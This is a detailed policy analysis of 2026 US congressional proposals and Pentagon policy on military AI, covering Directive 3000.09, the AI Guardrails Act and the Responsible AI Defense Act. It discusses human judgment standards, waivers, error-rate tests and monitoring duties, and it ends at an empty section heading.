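# Common safeguards in US congressional proposals on military AI: human judgment, operator competence, monitoring and accountability

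## What military AI is and which rules already apply to it

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that once required human perception or judgment, such as recognizing a vehicle in drone footage, sorting intelligence reports, guiding a missile, or choosing what to attack. Much of it has nothing to do with weapons. Legislators worry mostly about the part that affects the use of force, where a software error can kill people nobody meant to attack. In the United States, the main rule for that part is Directive 3000.09, a 2012 internal policy of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). In 2026, members of Congress introduced at least seven bills to put rules on military AI into law, and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, took up parts of them.

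### Two kinds of weapon and one kind of software

The bills deal with autonomous weapon systems, semi-autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. What separates them is who, or what, picks the target.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current public text of the directive, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. For example, a crew might launch a drone over a valley to destroy tanks, and the drone then finds a tank, classifies it and dives at it. The crew chose the valley and the type of target, but not the particular tank. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it, because it fires without waiting for the operator.

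A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person has identified. A semi-autonomous weapon may also track possible targets, point them out, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to hit. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. The drone over the valley therefore counts as autonomous, even though its crew told it what to look for.

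A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action but does not fire weapons. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analyzes intelligence and helps staff work out what to strike. A human reads its output and makes the decision. Several of the bills try to address how much that person really decides when the list is long and time is short.

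The meanings of these labels are not fully settled. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably, and there are competing definitions of "autonomous weapons". This matters for a bill because its safeguards don't cover weapons outside its definition.

### The targeting cycle

A strike comes near the end of the targeting cycle, which journalists often call the kill chain. A commander first sets objectives. Analysts then gather intelligence, identify people, buildings or equipment whose loss would serve those objectives, check their findings and nominate targets. Planners match each target with a weapon and estimate the damage, including harm to nearby civilians. A commander approves or refuses the strike, a unit carries it out, and analysts assess the result to inform the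 next cycle. When a target appears suddenly, the same steps may take minutes.

A semi-autonomous weapon enters the targeting cycle only at the strike. An autonomous weapon also does some of the identification, because it selects a particular target after launch. Decision-support software can be used at almost any other stage, from the first sorting of intelligence to the assessment after the strike. A rule that covers only the moment of firing therefore leaves out much of AI's role in targeting. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a comparison of the Senate bills, says it is doubtful that operators control much if they approve only the software's final output without examining the underlying data and assumptions.

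### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Department reissued it with revisions in January 2023. Its central standard requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Several of the 2026 bills copy this phrase.

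The directive's glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government defended "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service reads the standard as requiring human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not requiring a person to operate the weapon manually. On that reading, an officer who studies the valley, judges that only enemy armor is in it and releases the drone may well have met the standard, even though nobody looks at the tank before the drone hits it.

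Other requirements make the standard more concrete. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily and switch functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can do.

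Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review twice, before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it in the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. In the first review, the officials verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that plans for testing exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second, testing must have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Someone must also be monitoring for changes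 in the operating environment, the input data or the manner of use that could cause failures. If the algorithms, missions, environments or targets later change so much that the old approval no longer covers them, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

Four categories of weapon skip the senior review, though not ordinary testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
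- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that defend a base with personnel, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment (a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for instance);
- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that fire at equipment to protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

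The first exemption is by far the broadest. As worded, it depends on whether anyone intends the weapon to work autonomously in some mode, not whether its software could. The military service that owns the weapon also initially decides whether to submit it for review. Commanders need the senior officials' approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its category. But in cases of "urgent military need" the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review.

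The directive excludes, among other things, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and any system that is not a weapon system. That last exclusion leaves out decision-support software. If a missile launcher's own software points out possible targets to its operator, the directive applies to that function, but it seems not to apply when a separate program at headquarters does the same for a hundred launchers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes to close this gap by treating the software that links the steps of a strike as a weapon system itself. The Department has not publicly adopted that view.

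As Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters when the directive came out in 2023, it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). It is difficult to judge from outside how much the senior review constrains weapons programs. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). That might mean that nobody was building the kinds of weapons it covers, or that those being built were exempt. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023), a trade publication, reported that officials would not discuss which weapons were under review or had passed it.

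### Why a directive is weaker than a statute

The Department wrote the directive and can rewrite it. Its own rules require it to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years, and Horowitz gave that deadline as the reason for the 2023 version. The president can order changes sooner. A statute, by contrast, stays in force until Congress passes another one. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such a policy without Congress's approval.

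Since 2023, Congress has made it harder to change or waive the directive quietly by adding reporting requirements. Under section 251 of the 2024 NDAA, the secretary of defense must tell the congressional defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. Section 1066 of the 2025 NDAA requires the Department to give the committees a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* adds legal reviews to the yearly report and requires written notice of waivers within 30 days. The notice must identify the weapon, give the rationale and state how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

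All of these provisions require only disclosure. The deputy secretary must now disclose a decision to waive the review but does not need anyone's permission to make it, and these sections do not require the Department to keep the human judgment standard.

The 2026 NDAA went somewhat further on AI in general. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) highlights two sections. Section 1533 sets up a team to write a common framework for assessing the Department's AI models by June 2027, with assessments of major systems due by January 2028. Congress set no performance thresholds, and a system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the Department use it in a year. The paper points out that this could exclude a powerful tool used by a few specialists. Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and include guardrails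 to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". Here too, the strength of the requirement depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and at the end of June 2026 no public record showed whether it had met.

Two earlier, stricter proposals did not become law on their own. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which members of both chambers introduced in 2023, would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act of 2024 addressed AI weapons more generally.

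### A contract dispute and a war

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Department responded by, among other steps, designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, calls the response unprecedented coercion of an American technology firm. The Department signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI instead. No US statute or policy forbade fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute showed that a limit many people assumed to be law was a clause in a vendor's contract.

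In the same months, the public learned how widely the military was already using the software, through a series of disclosures collected by Just Security. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The admiral commanding the air campaign against Iran confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". A book by the journalist Katrina Manson traced Maven's use in targeting back to the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. In June the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated under oath that a version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to Maven's work in the Iran war. Nearly all of these disclosures concern decision-support systems, which the directive does not cover.

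### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Trump addressed both the contract question and the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. He told agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. He also gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" along with rigorous testing, systems that people can control, and commanders who remain accountable.

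People outside the government can't say with confidence what else the 2026 update changed. The memorandum does not identify any paragraph of the directive to remove or weaken, and it does not mention the human judgment standard, the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and the Department does not appear to have published a revised text. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publicity, in which case section 251 requires it to tell the defense committees. The only firm change is that the policy is now due for review every year, whereas the Department used to revisit it about once a decade. Annual review makes the standard easier to keep current but also easier to loosen, which is a fair argument for putting the most important parts into law.

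Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected within a week, in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June 2026. Nobody had written the update yet, although news reports made the letter sound like a verdict on the new text. Gallego opposed haste and any revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or curtail human judgment. He argued largely from military self-interest. A weapon that the Department fields in a hurry may hit American troops or a host country's civilians, he wrote, and the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there as a result. An adversary who understood this might manipulate the weapon to cause such an incident.

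He asked Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. Two of them go beyond the directive to cover decision-support systems. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire that starts with a software recommendation, and which staff handle the risk of civilian harm from such software. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he gave the news site NOTUS a broader reason, saying that taking people out of the decision to kill makes killing easier and so makes it easier to go to war.

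In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want it operating by October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the planners write in their memo that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

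### How a bill becomes binding

A member of Congress can introduce a bill on any day the chamber sits, but the bill has no legal force until it becomes law. A bill on military AI normally goes to the Armed Services Committee of its chamber. To become law on its own, it must clear that committee and pass the House and Senate in identical form. The president must then sign it, or Congress must override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Few such bills get that far. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

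Proposals have a better chance of becoming law through the NDAA because, as Basumallik and colleagues note, it is one of the few bills Congress treats as must-pass each year. Each chamber's Armed Services Committee drafts its own version, and members try to add their proposals by amendment. This is why five senators had military AI bills ready before the Senate committee met to draft. Members often introduce a standalone bill so that they have finished text for that meeting.

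Senator Mark Kelly's proposal took this route. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a version of it on 11 June 2026 and sent its NDAA to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill as a whole because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the Iran war. Committee approval did not make his provision law. The House still had to write its own version of the NDAA, and negotiators from both chambers then had to agree on a single text. Negotiators can keep a provision, weaken it, replace a duty with a request for a report, or drop it without giving reasons.

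Negotiators released the agreed text of the 2027 NDAA on 8 December 2026. Both chambers vote on a negotiated text as a whole, and it becomes law when the president signs it. Even then, how much it binds depends on its wording, since Congress can write a waiver or an exemption into a statute as easily as the Department can into a directive.

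## The AI Guardrails Act: three prohibitions and a waiver

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 17 March 2026, while the dispute over Anthropic's contract was still in the news. Two of its three prohibitions address autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the same subjects as the limits Anthropic had tried to keep in that contract. The third concerns nuclear weapons. All three bind only the Department of Defense. The bill is only a few pages long and had no cosponsors at introduction. It opens with the statement that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces.

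### What the bill would prohibit

The bill would bar the Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon", with no exceptions and no waiver. The one-page summary from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act*, gives the aim as keeping the decision to launch solely with the president. But the bill as worded seems to permit software that warns of an incoming attack, picks targets for a nuclear strike or advises the president to launch, because such software would not itself execute a launch or detonation. Section 1638 of the 2025 NDAA had already made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Slotkin's bill would add a flat prohibition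 to that statement of policy.

The surveillance prohibition bars the Department from using AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" individuals or groups in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The rule applies regardless of where the data comes from, so officials could not avoid it by buying location records from a data broker. Protection depends on where the person is, so it would cover a foreign student in Ohio but not an American living in Berlin. The prohibition also bars the Department in all cases from using AI solely to monitor or target speech, protest, worship and other lawful exercise of rights.

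Slotkin's office calls this a ban on "domestic mass surveillance", a phrase that does not appear in the bill. The text is stricter than that label in one way, since it protects a single person as well as a crowd. It is looser in that a "legal basis" may be less than a warrant, and the bill neither defines the term nor assigns anyone to check it. The word "solely" could also let officials avoid the absolute ban. If they used AI to watch a protest outside a base, they could claim to be protecting the base, and would then need only the legal basis.

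The remaining prohibition bars autonomous weapon systems from using lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". A drone that finds and kills people on its own would still be legal if the human judgment and supervision around it were appropriate, and critics dispute what "appropriate" means here, as they do in Directive 3000.09. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), the press release for the bill from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, describes a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". That test is probably easier to meet, because an officer who launches a drone has authorized it even if nobody watches what it does next.

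The bill adds the word "supervision" to the standard in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but doesn't define it. In the directive, an "operator-supervised" weapon is one whose operators can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. If Pentagon lawyers read "supervision" that way, a drone that lost its radio link and then killed someone would put the Department in breach of the bill. If careful planning before launch counts as supervision, the Department might not be in breach. The bill doesn't define "autonomous weapon system" either, though the directive's definition is the obvious one to use.

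All other uses of AI in autonomous weapons would have to be consistent with the directive "dated January 25, 2023". In June, the White House ordered the Department to rewrite that directive. If S. 4113 had been law by then, the Department could still have issued a new version, but the 2023 rules on testing, training and senior review would have kept their legal force, as would the 2023 exemptions and the directive's own waiver. Fixing the date would protect the directive from being weakened, but Congress would have to pass another law to replace any part that proved inadequate.

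### How the waiver works

Only the prohibition on autonomous weapons has a waiver. The secretary of defense would have to grant it personally, for a particular system, after certifying two things in writing to the congressional defense committees:

1. "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security of the United States" require the waiver;
2. the probability that the system will produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent" is no higher than the documented error rate of trained human operators doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions.

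The bill does not define "extraordinary circumstances". A waiver does not depend on a war, a declared emergency or an attack on American forces, and nobody outside the Department has to agree that the circumstances are extraordinary. The main limit is the verb "require", because a secretary who merely found the weapon useful could not honestly sign the waiver. A secretary could plausibly sign if an enemy jammed radio links so well that supervised drones stopped working. A secretary might also cite a rival's deployment of similar weapons, which the text does not clearly rule out.

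A waiver lasts up to one year. The secretary can renew it for up to a year at a time by certifying again, with no limit on the number of renewals. The secretary must notify Congress within five days after granting a waiver for a system's formal development or fielding. Another notice is due within five days after any change that makes the system's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures substantially different from what the waiver covered. The directive requires a new senior review after such a change. The bill clearly requires a notice and a certification, but it is unclear whether it also requires a new waiver.

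Each notice must give the waiver's rationale and expected duration, describe the weapon, and state where and when the military intends to use it. It must also cover performance in realistic conditions, training, measures against unintended attacks, the controls for switching functions on and off, monitoring after deployment, and the test results behind the error comparison. The notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if the secretary thinks one necessary. The bill requires far more detail than Congress must receive about waivers of the directive's senior review, and it sets a shorter deadline than the 30 days the 2026 NDAA allows. But Congress would learn of the waiver only after it was issued and would have to pass a law to undo it, probably over a veto.

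The bill's drafting also leaves unclear how the notice requirement applies to a development waiver. The notice must include results from developmental and operational testing, but a weapon that has not yet entered formal development can't have a full set of those results. Either the secretary could not lawfully complete the notice at that stage, or the Department would rely on tests of a prototype or a similar weapon.

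The waiver in S. 4113 has more conditions than the one in the 2023 directive, but it covers more. The directive's waiver covers only the senior review, not the human judgment standard. S. 4113 would let the secretary waive that standard for a system. Because its waiver applies to the "prohibitions" in the plural, it may also cover the duty to follow the directive.

Experts disagreed about how large a loophole the waiver creates. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the exceptions in this bill and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's "very strict", since senior officials would have to give a credible explanation. He conceded that a determined Department would find a way around Congress. John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, said that waivers are common in national security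 bills. But for weapons that could kill civilians with little human involvement, he preferred requiring Congress to vote for each system over relying on the executive's own determinations and reports. Chappell's argument is stronger on the "extraordinary circumstances" condition, because the secretary alone decides whether they exist. The error comparison is the only condition that evidence could contradict.

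### Machine errors and human errors

Just Security credits the bill with going further than the other Senate proposals by setting a benchmark that tests must meet. But the benchmark has two versions. The secretary certifies only the probability of results inconsistent with the commander's intent, while the test results in the notice must also cover the probability of "misidentifying a target" or "taking unintended action". The bill doesn't explain whether to add these errors together or compare each kind separately, which can determine whether a weapon passes.

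Suppose the Department tests a drone on 2,000 vehicles, 400 military and 1,600 civilian, and asks trained operators to judge the same vehicles under the same conditions. All numbers in this example are invented.

| What the testers count | Human operators | Drone | Does the drone pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles missed | 100 of 400 (25%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | Yes |
| Civilian vehicles chosen for attack | 16 of 1,600 (1%) | 48 of 1,600 (3%) | No |
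| All errors together | 116 of 2,000 (5.8%) | 68 of 2,000 (3.4%) | Yes |
| Civilian share of vehicles chosen for attack | 16 of 316 (5.1%) | 48 of 428 (11.2%) | No |

The drone makes far fewer errors overall because it rarely misses a military vehicle, so it passes on the combined count even though it would attack three times as many civilian vehicles. It is debatable whether misses should be counted. A miss seems inconsistent with intent, since a commander who wanted the tanks destroyed did not intend the drone to fly past one. But the directive's term "unintended engagement" covers only force used against the wrong people or objects, or with unacceptable collateral damage. Using that term would have kept misses out of the comparison.

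Some civilian deaths would not count as errors under either wording. If a commander accepts that a strike may kill three bystanders and it kills three, the result is consistent with the commander's intent.

The mix of vehicles in the test also affects the outcome. Suppose the testers move to a town where only 100 of the 2,000 vehicles are military, and the drone and the operators keep the same error rates. The operators now make 44 errors (25 misses and 19 errors on civilian vehicles) and the drone makes 62 (5 misses and 57 errors on civilian vehicles), so the drone fails the combined count it passed before. At these rates, it fails wherever civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by more than ten to one.

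Weather and terrain can change error rates. Just Security reports that in early tests the Maven software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. The drop shows how much one condition can matter, but the results are years old and Maven is a decision-support system, so they don't show how a current weapon would perform. They also leave out how often the software mistook other objects for tanks. The bill requires "realistic" tests and "equivalent conditions" for people and machines, but it does not expressly require the Department to test the weapon in the place or season where it will be used.

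The result also depends on which human operators the drone is compared with. In the example, the operators wrongly chose 1 percent of civilian vehicles. If they were tired, or had ten seconds for each vehicle, they might wrongly choose 4 percent, or 64 of the 1,600. The same drone, which wrongly chose 48, would then pass even if only civilian vehicles were counted. Rushed operators may well be the right comparison if the alternative in combat is a rushed operator, but not if commanders could give the crew more time. The bill leaves the choice to the Department, which would also have to produce the "documented" human error rate.

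The bill also leaves sample size open. If a drone selects none of 100 civilian vehicles as targets in a test, its true error rate could still be close to 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 civilian vehicles without a mistake. The bill specifies no confidence level and no independent evaluator. It also compares error rates rather than total errors, so a weapon that matched its operators' error rate but assessed ten times as many vehicles could attack ten times as many civilian ones.

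### A short list of bans or detailed rules

According to Slotkin's summary, some military decisions are too consequential for machines and must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". On this view, better software is no reason to lift a ban, because someone must remain accountable for each decision to kill. The nuclear prohibition follows this reasoning, but the secretary can waive the autonomous weapons prohibition based partly on the software's merits. A drone that made fewer errors than a human crew would satisfy the waiver's error comparison, but it would still be unclear who is accountable for the drone's mistakes.

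The political argument for a short list is stronger. People who would disagree over audits and testing offices can agree on a few prohibitions. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin said she expected her text to go into the Senate's defense bill from the start because it set limits that were "reasonable and not overly dictatorial". The same article quotes Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, urging Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war. The Senate committee copied the three prohibitions into its bill, without the waiver.

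The main objection to the bill is that it requires little to ensure that human judgment is sound. Just Security found that it was the only Senate proposal in its comparison that did not seek to ensure that people using AI understand it. A tired operator who doesn't know when the software tends to fail can't supervise it effectively. Slotkin's press release says that the safeguards would apply "across the full AI lifecycle", including monitoring after deployment, but the bill mentions training and monitoring only in the list of things the secretary must describe when waiving the third prohibition.

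The reference to the 2023 directive answers part of this objection, because it would give the directive's rules on training, testing and monitoring the force of law. But those rules apply only to weapons. The bill's nuclear and surveillance prohibitions cover AI of any kind, including decision-support software, but come with no training or monitoring rules. The bill adds no rules for software that recommends targets abroad while a person gives the order to fire.

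The bill also does not create a log of how the Department uses AI, a duty to report violations or an outside inspection. If an official ran an unlawful search on people in Michigan, the bill would not require any record beyond what the software happened to keep. It also sets no penalties of its own. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies military technology, asked in Responsible Statecraft what penalties violators would face.

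## The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act: review before use, with exemptions

Slotkin's short bill leaves out most rules on training, testing and monitoring. Such rules are central to a longer bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, S. 4707 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on defense appropriations, introduced it on 8 June 2026. It would add a section 4577 to title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. The Armed Services Committee adapted much of the bill for its own defense bill the week it was introduced.

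The bill would make it Department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable" while maintaining "continuous and rigorous human oversight". In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), a press release from his office, Senator Chris Coons said he wanted to prevent "deadly accidents or misfires" and also to get the technology into use. His office's one-page summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), argues that oversight is "not a brake on adoption" because it makes confident adoption possible.

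That is often true, but if an enemy jams the radio link, only a drone that can operate without supervision can still attack. Under the bill's wording, oversight should take priority in such a case, because "to the extent practicable" qualifies only the duty to maximize. However, an exemption later in the bill would let the secretary of defense choose the unsupervised drone.

The policy includes five general duties, which rework the AI ethics principles that the Department adopted in 2020. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI. Operators must keep a way to shut off a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. The bill replaces the principles' call for steps to minimize unintended bias with steps to ensure accuracy. Software can be accurate overall and still regularly mistake one group of civilians,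 such as young men, for fighters. The bill also omits the principles' call for auditable methods and data sources.

### Levels of judgment that grade risk

The secretary would have to sort every autonomous weapon and AI capability by the "appropriate level of human judgment" needed to reduce risks to troops and civilians. A weapon would be Level 1 if a failure would pose "little to no risk" to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk would be "moderate to high".

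These are levels of danger, and the bill never specifies what judgment is required at either level. It does not require an operator to approve each Level 2 strike, or even to watch it, and weapons at both levels go through the same reviews. A weapon's level therefore has no legal consequence. The sponsors' summary describes the system as "scaling human oversight requirements to the level of risk posed", but the bill's text contains no such scaling. A secretary could add it by writing rules for each level, but would probably also comply by only attaching the labels.

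Among AI capabilities, software is Level 2 if it uses data protected by the Privacy Act or federal health privacy rules, or if its failure would "severely affect" the Department's ability to carry out the software's mission. Neither test includes risk to life. A program that books dental appointments would be Level 2 because it handles health records, while one that drafts lists of people to strike would be Level 2 only if it used protected data or officials judged that its failure would severely affect the mission.

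The one effect of the level here is that the Department's privacy director must assess how each Level 2 capability affects privacy. That is useful for the dental program, but it does not limit whom the targeting program helps to kill.

### The two reviews

The bill takes most of its review process from Directive 3000.09 but changes who decides, what they review and how long their decision lasts.

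| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | S. 4707 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides before development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| Who decides before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman |
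| What they review | Autonomous weapons outside four exempt categories | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities outside ten exempt categories |
| How long the decision lasts | No fixed limit | Three years |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary can waive the whole review for urgent military need | Under secretary for research and engineering can waive an updated legal review |

The bill is stricter than the directive in some ways. It requires the first review before prototyping rather than before formal development, and the deputy secretary could not waive the reviews in an emergency. The bill also drops the directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, so a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself needs review however its owners intend to use it.

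But one official, whose main job is to develop new technology, would do work that the directive divides among four. The under secretary for policy, whose office is responsible for the directive, would have no say. The bill doesn't repeal the directive, so the Department could keep the larger panel as well, or drop it.

The checks fit weapons much better than other software. For example, the under secretary must verify that an AI capability will "complete engagements" within the time and area the commander intended, which is meaningless for a program that translates intercepted phone calls.

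The three-year limit on each verification is the most useful addition. Suppose the under secretary verifies a drone for development in January 2028 and engineers need four years to finish it. The verification lapses in January 2031, so the drone needs another review before development ends. If it passes the fielding review in January 2032, it must go through that review again after January 2035, "as if it had not been deployed".

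The bill does not make clear what happens to the drone between the lapse and the new review. It sets no deadline for the review and does not order units to stop using the drone in the meantime. "As if it had not been deployed" could mean that the military must ground the drone, or only that reviewers apply the same tests as before. The bill also places the new review under "such paragraph", but the paragraph mentioned just before deals with the three-year limit and contains no review. The drafters almost certainly meant the paragraph that sets out the two reviews. A more serious slip is that the repeat review covers weapons that the directive's process exempted, but not weapons it approved. Read literally, the text could leave an older approval with no expiry date.

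The bill also treats a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified. Without some such rule, the Department of Defense would have to review a drone again after even a minor change, such as a new battery. But the bill neither defines "substantially similar" nor specifies who decides. The Department's directive, by contrast, lists the kinds of change that can call for a new review. Engineers may retrain a drone's targeting software many times in three years, and the bill leaves unclear when the result is no longer substantially similar.

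### Waiving the legal review

Before the system is fielded, lawyers must update their earlier review of whether it is lawful. The under secretary for research and engineering "may temporarily waive" this update "for longer than one year" if the Department is deploying the system in a real-world conflict or for a "compelling national interest".

As written, the clause authorizes only waivers of more than a year, and only the word "temporarily" limits their length, even though an up-to-date legal opinion matters most during a war. The drafters may have left out a "no" and meant to cap the waiver at one year. Or they may have assumed that the under secretary could already waive the update for up to a year and needed special grounds only for a longer waiver, but the bill grants no such shorter waiver.

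The duty to update the review applies only to systems that "may have gone through the development pipeline" and passed the earlier review. If the Army bought a finished drone from a commercial supplier, it could argue that there was no earlier review to update. The directive separately requires a legal review of weapons that the military buys, but the Department can change that rule without Congress.

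### Testing and monitoring

The bill makes the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's weapons testing office, responsible for testing. The director must ensure that each system goes through the kind of realistic tests the directive requires, including looking for unexpected behavior and attacking the software as a hacker would. Operators and commanders must have and use training that explains what the system can't do.

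Testing continues after a system is fielded. When engineers change the system, testers must check that its safety features still work and look for new "operating states", such as searching, tracking or attacking. For instance, if an update let a drone go straight from searching to attacking, the director could require a retest of the whole system.

Most of these other duties also come from the directive. But under the directive the director evaluates only systems that the testing office already oversees, while the bill would have the director evaluate every system covered by the bill's policy. The office would take on this extra work even as the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut its funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

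Just Security groups the bill with proposals that don't necessarily specify benchmarks or who should do the evaluating. The criticism about benchmarks is fair. AI must be "robust according to design requirements", which the Department itself writes, and the bill has nothing like the comparison with human error rates in Slotkin's waiver. But the bill does make the director responsible for the evaluating.

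A bigger problem is that the Act's review before fielding doesn't include test results, even though testing happens before fielding, according to the sponsors' summary. The review before development does check for plans to establish reliability "prior to fielding". The fielding review requires safety measures, the legal update, a monitoring plan and proof that people can exercise judgment over the system. The directive's own fielding review does include test results.

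The bill's monitoring plan, or "monitoring regime", carries over the directive's duty to watch for changes that could make a system fail. For example, testers might approve a drone for hunting tanks in an empty valley, which then fills with tractors at harvest time. Someone should notice that the drone is encountering vehicles unlike those in its tests, and order new tests or keep it out of the valley. The unit or agency that owns the drone must also watch for changes that call for more testing.

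The bill doesn't set an error rate at which use must stop, and it doesn't require anyone to report failures or civilian deaths. Congress would get a yearly report "on the administration of this section" until January 2037, but the bill doesn't specify what the report must contain. The law already requires yearly reports through 2029 that cover the autonomous weapons the Department has approved. The new report would continue for eight more years but could be much less informative.

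### Exemptions

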